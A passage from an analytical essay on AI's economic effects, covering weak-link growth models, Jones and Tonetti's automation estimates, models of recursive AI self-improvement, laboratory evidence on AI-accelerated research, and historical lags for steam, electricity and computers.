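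Acemoglu then argues that even this estimate is too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He guesses that at most 73% of the exposed tasks are easy, and that AI will save only a quarter as much on the hard ones. Multiplying the estimate by 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, or about 0.8, reduces it to 0.53%. Without this reduction, and allowing for extra investment, he expects GDP to rise by roughly 1% to 1.5% over the decade.

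His multiplication is right, but his inputs are uncertain. If firms could profitably automate every exposed task, the result would be 2.9%. If the savings also doubled, the result would be 5.8%, or nearly 0.6 percentage points a year. The 23% is an estimate for one kind of AI, and the savings come from experiments published in 2023 with much weaker models than today's. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his choices and got 0.7 points a year, about ten times his figure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same method but counts 42% of jobs as potentially exposed, and still projects only a small gain.

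Acemoglu also leaves out some ways AI could matter. He doesn't count gains from improving tasks that machines already do. He discusses new tasks, but mostly to warn that some, such as making deepfakes, are harmful. He sets aside AI's effect on scientific research because he doubts that it will be large within ten years. The essay *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that this excludes the most important channel, since even a modest rise in the use of computing in research could double productivity growth. The objection is sound if his figure is meant to cover everything his title does, but it doesn't undermine the figure as an estimate of what chatbots save on existing office work.

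Actual productivity growth may already conflict with Acemoglu's forecast. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, believes that a large upward revision to the aggregate data shows signs of gains from AI. Acemoglu's figure implies an effect of less than 0.07 percentage points a year, which would be too small to detect in such data.

### What happens when some tasks cost nothing

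Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small savings. The effect of AI doing some tasks for free depends on how much production relies on the remaining tasks. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed shortly after launch because rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold, and the quality of everything else on board couldn't prevent it. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on the idea that one faulty part can ruin the whole product. Economists now call a task a weak link if production can't do without it and it improves slowly.

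Let X be the output of the tasks that AI is about to make free, Z the output of all other tasks, and Y total output. With an elasticity of 0.5 between the two groups, the standard formula becomes

1/Y = a/X + b/Z

where a and b are fixed weights. If markets are competitive, the first term's share of the right-hand side equals the share of all spending that goes on X. Call that share s. The second term is then (1 − s)/Y.

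As X grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and only (1 − s)/Y remains, so the new output approaches Y/(1 − s).

This assumes that the people and equipment that used to produce X are now idle. They made up a fraction s of all inputs, and those producing Z made up the other 1 − s. If the idle inputs all move to producing Z and are as productive as the inputs already there, Z rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and so does output. Together the two steps multiply output by 1/(1 − s)².

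If s is 0.02, output rises by 2.0% when the freed inputs are not reassigned and by 4.1% when they are. If s is 0.3, it rises by 43% and 104%, respectively. For any other elasticity σ below one, the exponents are σ/(1 − σ) without reassignment and 1/(1 − σ) with it.

| Elasticity | 2% of costs become free, inputs stay put | 2%, inputs move | 30% of costs become free, inputs stay put | 30%, inputs move |
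|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | × 1.01 | × 1.03 | × 1.17 | × 1.66 |
| 0.5 | × 1.02 | × 1.04 | × 1.43 | × 2.04 |
| 0.9 | × 1.20 | × 1.22 | × 25 | × 35 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

At an elasticity of one or more, production is possible with very little Z, so output grows without limit as X does. But the gain can be small. At an elasticity of exactly one, with s at 0.02, a millionfold increase in X raises output by only 32%.

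When the elasticity of substitution is below one, most of the gain from making one group of tasks more productive comes early. With s at 0.3 and an elasticity of 0.5, making the first group ten times as productive raises output by 37%, and making it infinitely productive raises output by 43%. Doubling the productivity of the other 70% of the economy, the weak links that limit output, would raise it by 54%.

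Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the version without reassignment in two examples. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 0.7% at 0.25. They also suppose that AI does half of all paid work for free. That half accounts for a third of GDP, so output rises by about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3 (they print 18%). A later essay by Jones assumes that cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, reports that the resulting rise in GDP is also 19%. That result fits an elasticity of 0.2.

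These numbers are small partly because the calculation leaves half the economy's inputs idle. If everyone AI freed from office work moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same elasticity of 0.2 would give a gain of 138%. In reality, some workers would move, but not all. Few accountants will become electricians within a year, but over 15 years many could retrain, and school leavers could go straight into the trades. So 19% is closer to a short-run answer, and the long-run gain should be several times larger.

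The gap widens as the number of weak links falls. Suppose that tasks accounting for 95% of costs become free and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Output rises 3.6-fold if inputs stay where they are, but about 72-fold if everyone can move into the remaining 5%. A 72-fold rise is growth of 9% a year over 50 years, or more than 50% a year over ten. Weak links can therefore hold growth down for a long time, but they don't rule out explosive growth. How sudden it is depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks.

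### What past automation shows

Jones and Tonetti try to measure that speed. They use official US accounts for the private business sector from 1950 to 2023 and data for five industries, including farming and computer manufacturing. No official series records which tasks machines do, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, firms automated 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

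Taking over a task does not itself raise productivity much. A firm switches when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, and at that point the saving is close to zero. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine goes on improving and the worker mostly doesn't. Jones and Tonetti therefore split total factor productivity growth, which averaged 1.2% a year, into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (how much faster machines improve than people)

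The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else unrelated to machines. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti start from measured growth in labour productivity, which was 2.3% a year after an adjustment for labour's share. Automation contributed to that growth by concentrating workers on fewer tasks, so that each remaining task got more of them. With an elasticity of 0.3, this effect is 1.7% divided by 0.7, or 2.4 points, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1%. The rest of the 1.2% must come from machines, and since capital's share averaged 35%, machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

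They then estimated that 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared if machines had kept improving at this rate but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The weak links would soon have limited the gains from better machines for the same third of tasks.

The calculation depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If the true rate of automation were half the estimate, the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1 and the baseline would rise to 1.1%, so automation would explain almost nothing. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and they warn in their January draft that using ChatGPT is the main weakness in their results. Asking several models and some industry historians to rate the same tasks would be an easy way to check the ratings.

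Jones and Tonetti assumed the elasticity of 0.3 and did not estimate it. Studies of how easily firms swap capital for labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of machines taking over new tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. The difference between the two elasticities also explains how Jones and Tonetti can disagree with Nordhaus, who puts the overall elasticity near one. In their model, a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker within a task, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another. While many tasks are ready to be automated, such an economy can look as if capital replaces labour easily.

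Their best direct evidence for weak links is the share of national income paid for computing. The number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50-million-fold since the 1970s, so this share should have risen sharply if computing were a good substitute for everything else. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew, as an elasticity below one predicts.

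But this evidence comes from computers that did what people had programmed them to do. The share rises when new uses add more spending than falling prices remove, as happened in the late 1990s. If AI can learn almost any office task, new uses could push the share up again, and for much longer. A rising share over the next decade would count against the weak-link view.

### Two simulated futures

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation also helps produce new ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. They run the model at two speeds.

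In the first scenario, AI continues the past pattern of automation. Growth in income per person rises slowly, from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are only 13% richer than they would have been on the old trend. Whether machines can do the last few tasks makes little difference for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines eventually do everything. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

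In the second case, every machine in the economy improves relative to people as fast as machines did in the computer industry, by 9.5 percentage points a year instead of 3.6. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives newer figures in slides from May, with growth on this path reaching 13% by 2040. American GDP grew by a little over 2% in 2025, so the country is not yet on this path. The dates are better read as showing that the process takes about 40 years once it begins.

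Revisions to Jones and Tonetti's model changed its long-term results more than its near-term ones. In January, their first path led eventually to explosive growth. By March, revised figures had put it just below the threshold, at 0.95 on a scale where growth explodes above 1, which still implies growth of 19% a year in the very long run. The gain by 2060 fell only from 19% to 13%. The model is therefore a better guide to whether a slow start is plausible than to where the economy ends up.

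### Can production be redesigned around a weak link?

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, all of them essential. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak in 2026, objects to this, and real firms do drop tasks. Video shops needed someone at the counter to hand over tapes, but streaming made that task unnecessary, so no machine had to take it over.

Jones and Tonetti answer this by defining a task broadly, as something people have always had to do, and treating new methods as new procedures for it. Farmers tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor. On this definition, the task in the video shop was to get a film to a customer, and streaming is a very productive way to do that. They also tried a version in which firms invent new goods that need new tasks, and report that many of the predictions were the same. The definition works for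 accounting, but if redesign happens inside tasks, the past rate of automation measures how quickly people used to think of new designs, and AI could change that.

The economist Dominic Coey (2026) makes a related criticism in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In the model, new ideas improve all machines together, but in practice inventors should aim at the bottlenecks. As everything else gets cheaper, the bottlenecks take a growing share of spending, so the reward for removing one keeps rising.

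Coey is right about the omission, but the incentive to automate bottlenecks isn't new. Nursing, teaching and building have been growing more expensive relative to manufactured goods for decades, and anyone who had automated them would have made a fortune, but inventors found this hard. Jones and Tonetti find that the rate of automation in private business has been fairly steady since 1950, slowing slightly after 2000. Coey's criticism therefore depends on AI making inventors better at automating bottlenecks, since the incentive alone has not been enough.

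Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", which could multiply much faster than people. The model already covers most of this, because its machines can completely replace workers in any task the machines do well enough. The important question is how soon digital workers become good at the remaining tasks.

His most useful point is about tasks that people and machines do together. Jones and Tonetti treat the tasks that people still do as pure labour, so a better computer does not make anyone faster at them. But an electrician with an AI assistant that reads the wiring plans and finds the fault may finish in half the time. In the calculation above, doubling the speed of the weak links raised output by 54%, so such help could matter more than fully automating other tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose their figure of 0.5% a year for human improvement "via introspection", and nobody has yet measured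 the rate with AI assistance.

### Is past automation a guide to AI?

Bayesian Investor accepts the model's logic but not the speed it predicts. The data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, so they contain almost nothing about AI that can learn many kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably keep doing for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, calming a confused patient at night and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030, when robots become as good as a typical worker, AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks the economy needs, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. These predictions rest mainly on the steady rise in the length of computer tasks that AI systems can complete, and on the claim that physical work will follow the same pattern.

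At the past rate of 1.7% a year, machines need about 40 years to take over half of the tasks that people still do. Taking over nine-tenths of them in ten years would require a rate of 23% a year. The fastest industry in the data, computer manufacturing, reached 4.2%. So even Jones and Tonetti's fast path assumes a much slower takeover than Bayesian Investor does, and anyone who agrees with the blogger about robots should expect the same equations to give growth well above 13% in 2040.

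Jones doesn't rule that out. In his essay's abstract, he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence speeds up growth, but says the vast majority of weak links must be eliminated first. He uses self-driving cars to show how long the last part takes, since they were still spreading more than 20 years after a robot car race in the desert in 2005. Self-driving is a fair example of a task that looked nearly solved for a long time, but it is weaker evidence about robots that learn many tasks at once, because progress on one task would carry over to the others.

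Once robots can do all essential work, the elasticity of substitution between human tasks and the rest no longer limits growth, but something else may. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the next limits, and Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create land or natural resources. Nordhaus is more optimistic, because the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the first electronic computers. That fall applies to information processing, whereas lifting a steel beam or melting the ore to make it takes a minimum amount of energy that no software can reduce. An economy of robots would therefore still have to expand its power stations as fast as it grew.

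## Checking whether AI can speed up its own improvement

Nordhaus assumes that the machines he simulates improve by 10% a year. If AI did the research that improves AI, that rate could rise, and a break might come much sooner than in his simulation. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so progress speeds up only if the extra research effort outweighs the extra difficulty.

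### A model in which ideas get harder to find

Most attempts to settle this start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, long before his work on weak links. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing, and let L be the number of researchers. Then

growth of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

The constant δ stands for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because teams working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above zero, because people tend to find the easy ideas first. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because research produces the growth, but growth can continue only if the number of researchers keeps rising, which the model does not explain.

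Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.8, and a fixed staff now improves the software by 20% a year. Once A has doubled, the same staff will manage only about 11.5% a year. To keep the rate at 20%, the laboratory would have to expand its staff by 16% a year. This is normal. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady.

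Now let AI do all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L equals C × A, where C is the amount of computing. Putting this into the equation gives

growth of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If the amount of computing stays the same, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(r − 1), where r = 1 + λ − β. In the example r is 1.2, so each doubling of A raises its growth rate by about 15%. With human researchers, each doubling cut the rate by 43%.

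Growth fades if r is below 1 and stays constant if r is exactly 1. If r is above 1, A becomes infinite on a definite date. To find the date, write a for A divided by its starting value, and g for the starting growth rate. The quantity a^(−(r − 1)) starts at 1 and falls by (r − 1) × g every year. It reaches zero, which means that A is infinite, after

1 / ((r − 1) × g) years

With r at 1.2, that is 25 years if growth starts at 20% a year and five years if it starts at 100%.

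| Years, starting at 20% | Years, starting at 100% | Growth rate compared with the start | A, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 2.5 | 2 times | 32 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 times | 3,125 |
| 24 | 4.8 | 25 times | 9.8 million |
| 25 | 5 | no limit | no limit |

(These are instantaneous rates, so a constant 100% would multiply A by about 2.7 in a year, not by 2.)

Most of the rise comes at the very end. In the slower case, growth takes more than 12 years, half the period, to go from 20% to 40%, which would not look like an explosion. The date can also be very distant if r is only just above 1. With r = 1.01 and a starting rate of 20%, it is 500 years away.

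No real quantity can become infinite, so the model must stop fitting before that date. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the date also depends on the assumption that growth follows a power of A. If the growth rate were proportional to the logarithm of A instead, the rate would still rise forever, but A would be finite on every date. Growth would then be explosive in the strict sense, but there would be no mathematical singularity.

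### Whether r is above 1

Historical data give the return to research, λ/β, rather than r directly. The return is roughly how many times A doubles when research effort doubles. It is above 1 exactly when r is above 1, but the two numbers differ, and many papers also call the return "r". A return of 1.2 means that r is 1.17 if λ is 1, and 1.08 if λ is 0.5. Using the return in place of r in the formula gives 25 years in the slower case, when the right answer is 30 or 60, depending on λ.

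Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, collected estimates of the return for several kinds of software. The estimates were about 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for allocating resources), 1.4 for training image recognition and 3.5 for general problem solvers. For AI software as a whole, they consider any value from 0.5 to 2 reasonable after allowing for the computing that experiments need.

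That range covers almost every possible outcome. If λ is again 1, a return of 0.5 makes r zero, and A rises by the same absolute amount each year. With a return of 2, r is 1.5, and software whose efficiency is now tripling every year would reach the singularity in under two years.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that software research alone would keep accelerating at about 50%. They are more confident about AI that designs better chips (65%) and about AI and robots that build more of them (80%). The return to chip research has been well above 1, and twice as many robots can build at least twice as much. These estimates leave out regulation and other human obstacles, and they describe their note as rough. The evidence also comes from human researchers, so it can show how quickly ideas get harder to find but not how well a million AI systems would search for them.

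### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

Besides software research, feedback can also run through chips and the wider economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models several research sectors within an ordinary economy. In its technological feedback loop, better software helps to design better chips, which run more AI researchers, who improve the software. In its economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more chips and more research.

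Growth accelerates if a 1% increase in one technology, after its effects have passed round every feedback loop, comes back as an increase of more than 1%. A loop's strength is the product of its links, so a single weak link weakens the whole loop. The strengths of separate loops add up, so if the software loop returned 0.7% and the loops through output returned another 0.4%, they would be enough together, though neither would be alone. In the full model, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of a matrix exceeds 1. Each entry in the matrix shows how strongly one technology or stock speeds up the growth of another, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which an initial increase is multiplied on each trip round the network.

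Davidson and colleagues need only three kinds of input to apply the test: the labour share, how fast ideas get harder to find in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI has taken over in each sector. If AI takes over tasks equally in every sector, growth becomes explosive once it does 13% of them. At 8%, long-run growth only doubles. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, they add that automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production, because the returns to chip research have been so high.

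Their best-known result is a simulation that reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors.

Two inputs make the date so early. The first is how fast AI already improves. Davidson and colleagues calibrate the simulation to current trends, and the computing needed for a given level of performance has been falling by about two-thirds a year. The single equation above gives a similar answer. With r = 1.2 and a starting rate of 110% a year, which is equivalent to tripling annually under continuous compounding, the singularity arrives in 4.6 years. The second input is the assumption that AI does every part of software research from the start of the simulation, so the six years run from that point, not from today.

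The 13% threshold depends most on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, which means the other 87% never hold production back. If the evidence for weak links is right, the threshold is doubtful. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Past automation, at 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, gives no reason to expect this, so any argument that it will happen has to rest on what AI itself can do.

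### What more researchers cannot speed up

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks that these models make research too easy to divide among many researchers. He gives the example of a robot factory, which could not double its productivity within ten minutes however many engineers it hired, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. The ceiling rises with better tools, such as a simulator that lets the factory test many changes side by side, or software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

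The result depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, nothing changes. But suppose the ceiling is already holding research back and rises by only 0.9% for each 1% rise in A. In the example with r at 1.2 and growth starting at 20% a year, r effectively falls to 1.1, and the singularity moves from year 25 to year 50. If the ceiling rises by only 0.8%, r effectively falls to exactly 1, and growth stays at 20% a year forever.

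In AI research, the ceiling has two main causes. Many experiments have steps that must run in order, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any of them finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, which is hard for copies of one model because they tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

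He expects a large one-off gain when AI takes over research, since automated researchers don't need years of training and can share their notes instantly. He also thinks an explosion remains likely, but he objects to the evidence. A high return to research in the past shows that an explosion is possible, but researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises. They could, for instance, give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time and record when the extra agents stop helping.

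Ord finds a related limit in what he calls the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. A mathematical singularity requires this time to shrink towards zero. If a laboratory always needs at least a month to train and test a new system, and each system is twice as efficient as the last, efficiency rises 4,096-fold in a year. That would be extraordinary, but it is steady exponential growth. Even if each system brought a larger improvement than the one before, A would still be finite on every date.

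Another weakness is that the basic equation counts researchers but ignores how good they are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led much of OpenAI's early work on language models. The equation implies that enough first-year computing students would do better AI research than Radford, which is implausible. Many mediocre AI researchers may therefore contribute much less than the equation implies, but it also leaves out the fact that AI systems get better at research.

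A shortage of computing power could also limit how fast AI improves itself. Experiments took about 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If experiments hold back research, a laboratory with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips would have most of them waiting to run experiments. Economists have used past changes in the prices of researchers and chips to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips, but the results were inconclusive. Some new algorithms also help only in larger training runs, so a laboratory that stopped adding chips might soon run out of improvements it could use.

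More chips would relieve this limit, and the world's stock has been doubling about every seven months. But software cannot reproduce a chip factory, which somebody has to build, supply with power and machines, and use to make each new chip design before anyone can test it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists training data alongside computing as a possible limit on progress. The loops through chips are therefore stronger than the software loop but slower, so AI progress could accelerate for a while on software alone and then settle to the pace at which people and robots can build.

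### Why output could lag behind

AI could improve much faster for some time with almost no effect on GDP. Suppose a laboratory that used to need a year to make its software three times as efficient now needs four months. GDP measures what customers pay for the laboratory's products and what the laboratory spends on new data centres, not how quickly its software improves.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, and broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. AI needs only the narrow ones to speed up its own improvement. An AI can look for a faster algorithm by trying thousands of variations and keeping the one with the best score, but there is no such clear score for running a care home. Progress could therefore become very fast in software and mathematics while remaining ordinary almost everywhere else, and weak links would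 limit how much the fast-moving fields could add to total output.

Data could widen the gap between industries that automate early and the rest. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI learns a task from records of the task being done. Industries that already use AI heavily produce more of these records, which make AI better at the same work. If little of what AI learns there is useful elsewhere, a small part of the economy automates quickly while most of it still runs on labour. But the gap is temporary in the model as long as some knowledge eventually spreads between industries. Machines then take over almost everything in the long run, and if owners also keep investing in new machines, growth explodes.

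A speed-up in AI research would also be hard to sustain for long without affecting the wider economy. Once a laboratory has to buy ever more chips to keep improving its AI, it needs revenue from customers whose own businesses are earning more. Investors can cover the shortfall for a few years, as they do now. So flat GDP growth is weak evidence against a speed-up in AI research this year, but it would be fairly strong evidence against one that had been under way for a decade.

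### What the laboratories' records show

In 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, and a laboratory's discoveries may not increase in proportion to the code it produces.

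Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much AI would have to boost research for its own improvement to keep accelerating. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In past data, tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. They set the return to research at 1, since software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Under those assumptions, the loop keeps accelerating on its own only if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

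They then estimate the actual figure using data from Anthropic, whose models gained 16 points between February 2025, when there was little evidence that AI made engineers faster, and mid-2026. During that period, the company's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, because staff were assessing themselves and because AI speeds up engineering tasks more than research as a whole.

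This is the best available estimate for a single laboratory, but the threshold is less certain than it looks. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list puts the growth in software efficiency at tenfold a year rather than threefold. With their figure for research effort unchanged, that would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold from the 9% they calculate to about 7%. If research effort has grown faster than they assume, as OpenAI's 100-fold figure may indicate, the threshold would be higher. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each point to grow as AI improves.

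Google DeepMind has published a more direct measurement in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model. The Russian technology site iXBT summarises the findings in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) ("Google announces self-improving AI; the company's own report sees no speed-up"). The company's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributes to more investment and computing. The company also surveyed 12 senior staff and concluded that AI had not significantly sped up its research from end to end.

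The two rates differ by 30%, but with only about half a year of data, the company could not tell a speed-up of that size from none. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large jump than against a modest one. Other figures in the report suggest why there was no large jump. AI wrote more than 75% of the production code, but AI agents handled only 11.9% of code changes without human help in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had failed.

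Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, appeared to disagree. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop its successors, had contributed to faster releases and better models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He did not explain how. In Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, a Spanish account of the interview, he also credited the company's own chips and bets it had made six or seven months earlier, and insisted that there was no sudden change.

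Kavukcuoglu was explaining his company's success, while the October report measured whether its rate of progress had changed, so both can be right. If ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to stay on its old trend. AI could be supplying much of that extra effort, and be a major cause of the latest gains, without changing the trend. There is also reason to give his account less weight than the index, because he was speaking to a newspaper in a year when Alphabet's plan to spend about $205 billion, mainly on AI, worried investors.

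According to a Gladstone AI report cited by iXBT, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expect full recursive self-improvement to begin within three to 12 months of October 2026. If they are right, DeepMind's index should be rising much faster than 0.091 points a month by late 2027, and by more than the company's extra computing power can explain.

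## Comparing AI with steam, electricity and computers

However fast AI improves in laboratories, it can raise output elsewhere only after firms adopt it. Steam, electricity and computers each took 35 to 80 years from first use to reach their largest effect on productivity. Economists who expect AI to change the economy gradually rely heavily on these cases, so it matters why the delays were so long and whether the same causes will slow AI's effects.

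### Four dates for each technology

Comparisons between technologies often go wrong because they measure different events. For example, comparing 40 years for electricity with two months for ChatGPT compares the time electricity took to transform factories with the time ChatGPT took to reach about 100 million users.

Four dates make the comparison fairer. First practical use is the year when someone starts using the technology for ordinary paid work. The halfway date is when half of its potential users are using it. Reorganised production begins when firms reorganise their work around the technology instead of fitting it into their old methods. The peak productivity effect comes in the years when the technology adds most to growth in output per hour.

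| | Steam in Britain | Electric motors in American factories | Computers in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First practical use | 1769 (Watt's patent) | 1883 | 1951 |
| Half of users | 1830s | about 1918 | about 1997 |
| Reorganised production | 1840s to 1860s | 1920s | 1990s |
| Peak productivity effect | 1850–70 | 1919–29 | 1995–2004 |
| Years from first use to start of peak | 81 | 36 | 44 |

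Some of these dates are debatable. Steam engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, and counting from then would lengthen the lag for steam to 138 years. Counting from the first personal computers of the mid-1970s would cut the lag for computers to about 20 years. The halfway date is also based on a share of power for steam and motors, but on a share of workers for computers.

### Steam

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts measured how much steam added to British growth using a method that other economists had developed for computers. The calculation is like the one for total factor productivity, with steam power per worker weighted by its share of national income. He also counted the gain from steam power becoming cheaper to supply.

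Between 1800 and 1830, steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year. But income from steam engines was only 0.4% of national income, so this increase added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to overall growth. Even a fast-growing technology has little effect on overall growth until it makes up a sizeable part of the economy.

| Technology and period | Points added to yearly growth in output per worker or hour |
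|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain, 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain, 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain, 1850–70 | 0.38 |
| Steam, Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Information technology, US, 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| Information technology, US, 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| Information technology, US, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

The table comes from Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, which puts the lag between Watt's steam engine and the peak of steam's contribution at about 80 years. The published article, Crafts (2004), puts it at about 100 years. Both figures fit the data because the peak lasted from 1850 to 1870. Railways accounted for about two-thirds of steam's contribution in those years.

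Steam power spread slowly mainly because it was expensive. A Lancashire textile mill paid about £20 a year per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830. Water was often cheaper, and in 1830 the country got equal amounts of power from water and steam. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and wasted coal. From the 1840s, manufacturers could build boilers that withstood high pressure, and the cost fell to £8 by 1870. Even then, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farms and most services used hardly any.

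Crafts did not count gains that steam produced indirectly, such as larger factory towns or cheaper shipping. He thinks these were negligible before 1850 and perhaps substantial afterwards, so including them would make steam's estimated effect larger but no earlier.

### Electricity

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts and belts turned from morning to night, even if only one machine was in use. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

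*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) uses the engineering journals of the time to trace how electric motors replaced this system. At first, owners put a motor where the steam engine had been and left the shafts and belts in place. In the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually each machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

The energy savings mattered little, because coal or electricity for power made up at most about 3% of production costs, and using a quarter less saved less than 1%. The larger gain came from layout. Machines no longer had to line up with shafts, so a factory could arrange them in the order of production and run cranes overhead where the belts had been. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30% or more with the same floor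 space, machines and workers. Firms with disappointing results were probably less likely to report them.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machines | Years since first factory use |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 1899 | 5% | 16 |
| 1909 | 25% | 26 |
| 1919 | 53% | 36 |
| 1929 | 78% | 46 |

These shares come from Devine's earlier report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. Electricity was no more common in homes. David (1990), the economic historian who made electricity the standard comparison for computers, found that only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899.

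The productivity gains came in the 1920s. For about three decades, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, according to David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a general cause.

Changes in the labour market were another general cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 bought 50 to 70% more than they had ten years before. Employers therefore had good reason to choose workers more carefully, keep them longer and use them better. David and Wright attribute the surge to these changes and electric motors together. Motors alone might have produced a smaller boom, so predictions of an AI boom based on electricity may be too high.

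### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had used computers since 1951 and had bought them in large numbers for 20 years, yet output per hour had grown slowly since the early 1970s.

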